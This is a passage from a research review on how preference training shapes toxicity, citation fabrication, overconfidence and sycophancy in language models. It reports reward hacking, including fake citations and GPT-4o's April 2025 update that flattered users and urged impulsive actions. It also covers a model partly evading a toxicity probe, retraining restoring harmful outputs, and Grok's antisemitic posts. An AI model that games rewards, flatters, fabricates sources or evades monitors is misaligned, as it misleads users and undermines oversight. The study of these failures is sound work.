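Even so, when Li and colleagues lowered the activations of the 36 neurons it led to, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is compatible with the finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because Li and colleagues chose how far to lower the activations, while Yang and colleagues moved them only as far as DPO had. The neurons can control toxicity in mGPT without being the main route by which DPO reduced it.

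Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the 17 languages, these had the least text in mGPT's original training data, and the model represents their sentences less like the English equivalents. The researchers measured this similarity by checking how often they could use the model's internal states to match a toxic prompt with its English translation. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages with more correct matches, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages had the most correct matches and the largest drops in toxicity.

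The rarest languages might benefit even less, but the study couldn't include them because Perspective doesn't score them. The study also didn't examine how well the training reduced culture-specific insults.

### Using a probe as the training signal

A probe might detect problems that the text alone doesn't reveal, such as a model stating something it internally represents as false. This makes probes attractive as a reward, but by Goodhart's law a probe may stop working once training optimizes for its score. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that had not yet had preference training.

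The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the researchers used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, which formed a pair for DPO. In a comparison run, they used an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs instead. They then tested probes that had played no part in the training and new probes trained on the finished model. The last two columns show how often these probes ranked a random toxic reply above a random civil one.

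| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | Unused older probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| One probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
| Ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three versions improved. The probes still worked well after training with probe-selected pairs, including the probes that had selected those pairs (98 to 99%). The probes did worse after training with the classifier's pairs.

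There was little reason for the probe to fail after DPO, because training never rewarded the model for changing its internal activity to evade the probe. The probe scored only the original model's replies, before training began, and DPO then used only the text of those replies. This is a simpler explanation than Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that DPO gives the model an incentive to preserve the features a probe uses.

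Another of their experiments tested this danger more directly. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a penalty whenever a single probe classified its internal activity as toxic, so the model could reduce the penalty by changing that activity. Toxic replies still rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. Afterwards, the original probe ranked replies correctly 94% of the time, compared with 97% for newly trained probes. The model may have learned to evade the original probe slightly, but toxicity was still easy to detect.

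These differences are small, and each result comes from one training run, with toxicity measured on only 100 prompts. A working probe also doesn't show whether the model can still produce toxic text as easily as before. It shows that the model's activations differ between toxic and civil replies, but a model that recognizes an insult in order to answer it politely also needs to distinguish toxic text from civil text.

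### Removed or left unused

Another test is to retrain the model on a few toxic examples, which shouldn't restore most of its ability to produce toxic text if that ability is really gone. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 medium with DPO, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. Brief retraining on a handful of toxic examples raised the score to 0.357, nearly half of the way back.

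The paper's own method is meant to erase the difference between toxic and civil text inside the model. A small second network is trained to predict from the model's running state whether a token belongs to a toxic continuation. The language model is trained to make that prediction impossible while staying close to its original behavior on civil text. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.206, and the same retraining raised it to 0.294. Retraining reversed about 29% of the reduction, compared with 46% for DPO, so the method made toxicity harder to recover but didn't eliminate it.

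Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B, where DPO appeared to hold up better. But they report identical scores for that model after retraining on toxic text and after retraining on harmless text, which may be a copying error.

Findings from larger models complicate the idea that preference training only hides an ability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied released chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They searched for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals. The models kept most of their other abilities but became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Weights found using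 requests for malicious software also mattered for hate speech.

This separation was much clearer in chat models than in the same models before tuning. In OLMo3-7B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the separation grew gradually and became especially clear after preference training with DPO. Preference training therefore seems to concentrate critical parts of how a model produces harmful text into fewer weights. The researchers caution that additional training of any kind might contribute to this.

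Even with those weights removed, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, and retraining on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. However, Orgad and colleagues mostly studied compliance with dangerous requests, which is a different behavior from continuing a sentence with an insult.

The evidence therefore suggests that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text but stops using it. This evidence is strongest for small models trained with DPO on artificial pairs of toxic and civil text, where researchers have examined the weights directly and reversed the effect. Several details may not carry over to other models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared five models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and found the strongest signs of toxicity in early layers of TinyLlama but in late layers of Llama 3.2.

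The internal changes also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of preference training in three families of open models. DPO made the internal signals of preference harder to separate with a linear probe, GRPO made them easier to separate, and PPO left them largely unchanged. Studying DPO therefore can't establish what happened inside InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with PPO. For chat models with billions of parameters, the evidence that toxic abilities are left unused rather than removed comes more from how readily retraining brings harmful answers back than from finding unchanged toxic vectors.

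## Measurements and incidents in released models

Some developers publish their models at every stage of training, so outsiders can ask each version the same questions and see when a behavior appears. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses this method to study invented references. A made-up court case seems as well sourced as a real one to a reader who doesn't look it up, so rewarding well-sourced answers could easily teach a model to invent sources.

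### Fake citations at each stage of training

In earlier studies that Naboulsi cites, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before they answer.

The new study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known works, and another third concern real but rarely cited works. The rest have no correct citation, so any source a model gives for them must be fake.

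Twelve versions of open models from three families answered the questions: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family included a pretrained base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO, and the final release. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. Software checked every citation against databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search checked those the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

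For the rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data or reward was used. That stage multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 10. After DPO the odds were 17 times those of the base models, and the last stage of training left them at that level. The large early rise fits Schulman's argument about imitation, although supervised fine-tuning had reduced invented content in InstructGPT when the model worked from a given text.

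Base models also rarely cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model included a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 55% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after DPO. Part of the increase in fake citations therefore comes from models citing sources more often.

Naboulsi got a cleaner result by changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication in the tuned models from 34% to 74% of answers. In the base models it lowered fabrication from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. A prompt that asked for an equally long answer, without mentioning sources, produced fabrication in 45% of the tuned models' answers, so length explains less than half of the increase. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation, across all twelve models, from 68% under the plain prompt to 32%.

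Some of the jump from 34% to 74% arises because the study counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is fake. If each citation has a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation counts as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two counts 64% of the time. Naboulsi later added three models and tested how much this matters. Asking for sources multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.8 times as large in tuned models as in base models, and 2.3 times as large when the analysis held the number of citations fixed. For unknown reasons, one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a tuned model, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for sources.

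### Reward hacking or obedience?

To test whether a reward that doesn't verify citations would favor this behavior, Naboulsi built a simple scorer that rates an answer only on how many citations it has, whether their format is correct, and whether the authors and journals look plausible. Naboulsi trained the scorer on Tülu 3 answers and then used it to compare answers from OLMo 2. The final model's answer scored higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the scorer was rewarding almost only the number of citations. The test doesn't show that any of these models was trained with such a reward.

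One prediction of the reward-hacking explanation also failed. A model trained on text about a famous paper can meet a demand for sources with accurate details, but for an obscure work it has to either invent them or indicate that it doesn't have them. Naboulsi therefore expected fabrication to rise most steeply for rarely cited works, but it rose about as steeply for well-known ones. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

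Instruction-following could explain the main results just as well. Tuned models do what a prompt asks, and a model that can't look anything up can meet a request for two sources only by recalling them or making them up. This explanation overlaps with reward hacking, because raters who reward compliance without checking the sources would teach a model to make them up. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

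The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between models. In a check of 150 citations, the study's procedure caught 78% of the fakes, and 22% of the citations it called fake were real. The author alone provided the human labels, and the paper is a preprint. Partway through the work, the language model that judged citations began labeling more of them fake for unclear reasons, though the shift didn't differ detectably between training stages. The effect of the prompt is more sensitive to how citations are checked. The registered procedure accepted database matches without review, and after finding that 8 of 20 sampled matches were wrong, Naboulsi had the doubtful ones judged again. Before that correction, the rise in the tuned models was from 32% to 57%.

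The study also trained probes on the internals of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. A probe trained on some of the model's real and fake citations ranked a random fake above a random real one 89% of the time on other questions. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. At least in this small model, the network therefore contains information that separates fake citations from real ones, though that doesn't mean the model uses it.

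### Errors that come with high confidence

A user can guard against hallucination if the model is visibly unsure when it is wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show this uncertainty, using five pairs of open models, each a base model and its released chat version. The models answered about 22,000 short factual questions. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer.

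The table shows how many answers given with at least 95% confidence were wrong. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and give the wrong answers as a share of all answers at that confidence.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat version | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
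| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was wrong less than 5% of the time, as it should be, but the chat versions were wrong up to a quarter of the time at the same confidence. Their overall accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4's calibration had also shifted toward overconfidence after post-training, as exponential tilting predicts.

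Repeating the question gives little protection against confident errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and the chat models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. A safeguard that abstains when two answers disagree, like the one Kalai and colleagues tried, would miss most of those errors.

Part of the difference comes from the chat format. The researchers tested three of the chat models on the same bare prompts as the base models, without the markers that normally surround a user's message. These chat models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models, and the researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the rise. Their counts support this only for Mistral 7B, where removing the format eliminated about 49% of the increase. Removing it eliminated about 66% of the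 increase in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B.

An audit like this can show that a released model differs from its base version, but it can't easily show why, because outsiders control neither the data nor the reward, and a chat version has usually gone through several kinds of training. The researchers also tested a change to the training itself. DPO normally rewards widening the gap between two answers without limit, so they capped the gap according to the model's uncertainty. In Mistral 7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, while scores on general reasoning tests held up. Widening the gap without limit is therefore probably one cause of overconfidence, though most of the confident errors remained.

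In other measurements, by contrast, fully trained models were more factual than versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Qwen3 4B to write biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, on a large public dataset, declined one request, and Wikipedia supported 34% of its claims. The chat model that Alibaba released, after its full training, declined 243 requests, and Wikipedia supported 61% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. It also made more supported claims in total, about 6,100 against 2,700, so it wasn't more accurate just because it said less. Becker and colleagues also found that DPO and the reinforcement learning after it made OLMo 3 7B more factually reliable than supervised fine-tuning alone.

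These results can all be true, because tuning can teach a model to decline questions about obscure people and still make it more confident in its wrong answers. The results also depend on the baseline. Naboulsi, like Huang and colleagues, compares tuned models with base models, while Becker and colleagues report an improvement over supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which much of the fabrication seems to begin.

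### Several measures at once

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained the models themselves, which gave them the control that audits lack. They fine-tuned four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the preferred replies in about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then applied PPO or DPO. These models are small and old by current standards, and none was a product.

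Toxicity hardly changed overall. It rose slightly with supervised fine-tuning and fell again with PPO or DPO. Perspective rated 5.7% of the preferred replies in the training data as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred replies probably taught the models some toxic language, and training on comparisons between preferred and rejected replies then reduced it. InstructGPT's toxicity had also stayed about the same when it was given no special instructions.

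Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT had improved greatly on the same questions, but it was far larger, generated free-form answers, and was fine-tuned on data from screened labelers. These opposite results make it hard to defend any general claim about how preference training affects truthfulness.

Bias changed the most. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of stereotyped statements before training and more than 80% afterwards. Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since training on helpfulness may teach a model to agree with whatever a user claims. A general tendency to agree would also explain the one improvement they found, which was on a test of moral judgment. The models failed to recognize 57% of wrong actions before training and about 40% afterwards. Every action in that test was wrong, so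 the right answer to "is this against human morality?" was always yes, and a model that had only become more agreeable would score better.

Many newer models get further training to reason at length before they answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models. It measured toxicity using Perspective's score on about 1,200 toxic sentence openings, shown here as a percentage.

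| Model | Neutral instruction | Told to avoid toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Distillation from a stronger reasoning model | 20.3% | 13.8% |

The fine-tuned models were more than twice as toxic as the chat models, and an instruction to avoid toxic text hardly helped. Their toxicity may be one symptom of broad damage, since they also answered almost no questions about recent news correctly and refused 83% of ordinary questions about right and wrong. Distillation, which also trains a model to imitate written-out reasoning, barely raised toxicity, so imitation itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

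The GRPO result bears more directly on rewards. These models earned reward for correct answers in mathematics or code, regardless of civility, so training put little pressure on them to stay civil. Such training can undo what earlier preference training achieved, though this differs from gaining a high score by being toxic. The comparison isn't a true before-and-after test, because DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, descends from a distilled DeepSeek model rather than the Qwen chat model used as its baseline.

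Kini and colleagues suggest that developers watch KL distance as a warning sign, because models that had drifted far from the baseline tended to behave worse. Their toxicity results support this only weakly. On neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled model they measured had a slightly larger KL distance than the GRPO model (357 against 346), yet distilled models were on average much less toxic.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

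On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

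The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

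An invented example shows how a useful signal can cause this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a candid one, while users' ratings score it 1 point above. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to favor flattery even though neither score has become less accurate.

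OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that had entered the reward, so a model that won approval by flattery would pass it. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model had a similar weakness.

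This is probably the clearest public case of reward hacking by preference data in a widely used product, and it matches the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in raters. But the only evidence is OpenAI's own account. The company published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal but kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the signal caused. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

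According to the fuller account, OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and they hadn't directly blocked launches. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good.

### More claims and more false ones

The week before that update, OpenAI had released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that they hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1. The figures come from PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public facts about people. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who republished the figures on his blog, noted that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of the test. The table's last column assumes that an answer can't count as both right and hallucinated.

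| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* explains that smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It attributes o3's hallucinations to the model making more claims overall, both true and false.

The figures are consistent with that explanation. Compared with o1, o3 answered another 29% of the questions. Its right answers rose by 12 percentage points and its hallucinations by 17, so about three in five of the additional answers were false. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 when wrong answers aren't penalized, but lower when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points. Accuracy-based grading therefore favors o3, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks would predict, but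 the card doesn't establish that such grading caused the change.

Training on reasoning may also teach a model false facts directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable answers, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a model that makes several false statements before reaching a correct answer receives full reward for the whole text. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models memorize these false statements. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions, collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and turned each one into a multiple-choice question.

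The models picked a false statement 4.8 percentage points more often after they were rewarded for text containing it. For false statements from questions that weren't used in training, the rise was only 0.2 points. Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference. If a model stated in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then corrected this, it became about as likely to choose Arizona later as if it hadn't. Rewarding a false statement also made the models 7% less likely to abstain on it.

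The effect is small for any single statement, but 25 to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing an option in a test isn't the same as stating it unprompted. Most of their runs also had no KL penalty, and adding one might have limited the effect. Nobody has shown that this happened in o3, but the experiment measures one way a reward for correct answers can teach a model falsehoods. A reward that also checks the reasoning, like Li and Ng's, is meant to address this problem.

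OpenAI's next generation of models hallucinated less, according to the company's figures. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and declined to answer 52%. In the test for their *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63%. If GPT-5-thinking-mini and GPT-5-mini are the same model, a change in the setup moved its abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Rates from different companies, or from different reports by one company, are therefore hard to compare unless an independent group runs the same test on all the models.

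The *Nature* paper reports that four large commercial models all scored below zero on SimpleQA with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer. Each therefore gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions about obscure facts, so this isn't the error rate of ordinary use, and the developers have since released newer models. The result does show that hallucination remained common in leading models on such questions.

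### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In some, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and suspended the bot's replies, then apologized on July 12.

xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model that had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions it identified included lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said these led Grok to echo users' extremist posts when it should have declined to answer.

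If xAI's account is right, the incident is evidence about instructions more than about preference data, because the bot's behavior changed while the underlying model stayed the same. It resembles InstructGPT producing toxic text on request, and it fits the laboratory evidence that tuned models keep the ability to write such text. But xAI's explanation is as hard to check from outside as OpenAI's, and the company didn't publish the training data or rewards that would show why a few lines of instruction had so much effect.
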